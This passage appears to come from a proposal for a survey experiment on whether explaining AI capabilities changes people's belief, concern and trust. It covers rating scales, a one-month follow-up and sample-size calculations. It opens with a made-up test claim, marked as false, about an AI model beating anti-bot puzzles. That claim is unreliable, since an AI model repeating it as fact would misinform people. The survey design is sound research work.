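- **Not in the material, false:** "In a 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra solved more anti-bot puzzles than people did."

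The claims about new tasks show whether people draw sensible conclusions or simply decide that AI can do everything.

The survey should measure belief, concern and trust separately, in that order. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, offers a good model for measuring belief. It asked people before and after the conversation how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that a statement was true. A note reminded them to rate the theory itself, not the quality of the AI's summary of it. A trial about capabilities needs a similar note reminding people to rate whether the claim is true, not whether it is good news. To measure concern, the survey could ask how worried people are about AI in medicine, for example. Trust needs two questions, one about AI systems and one about whoever wrote the material, because an honest account of failures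 could lower trust in the systems and raise trust in the writer.

People should answer again about a month later, with no further material. Each half of the sample should start with a different set of claims and swap at the follow-up, so that nobody can repeat earlier answers. Lasting effects are possible, since in a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, those conversations responded to each person's own reasons, and the effect of a text that is the same for everyone may fade faster.

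### How many people to ask

Small improvements need large samples. Suppose that without any explanation 50% of people judge a claim correctly, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 55%. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. These standards correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula:

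people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The variance of a yes/no result at 50% is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so:

2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,570

The trial therefore needs roughly 1,570 people with the written statement and 1,570 without it. Because a separate coin toss decides who gets the demonstration, the same 3,140 people can be used to test both explanations, with about 785 in each of the four cells. This works as long as the two explanations don't strongly affect each other. Testing whether they do would require many more people.

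By comparison, Chen and colleagues had about 116 people per group. That was enough for their question, because averages over many seven-point ratings are more precise than one yes/no answer. With a single yes/no question, a study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

Asking about 12 claims instead of one also makes each person's score more precise. If a person's answers to different claims correlate at 0.1, the variance of the average score falls from 0.25 to about 0.044, and 275 people per group are enough to detect the same five-point rise.

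Recruiting 1,570 people per group still makes sense because the follow-up needs a larger sample. If half of the effect has faded after a month, the researcher has to detect a difference of 2.5 points instead of 5, which quadruples the sample from 275 to 1,100 per group. If one person in five doesn't come back, the trial has to start with about 1,375 per group.
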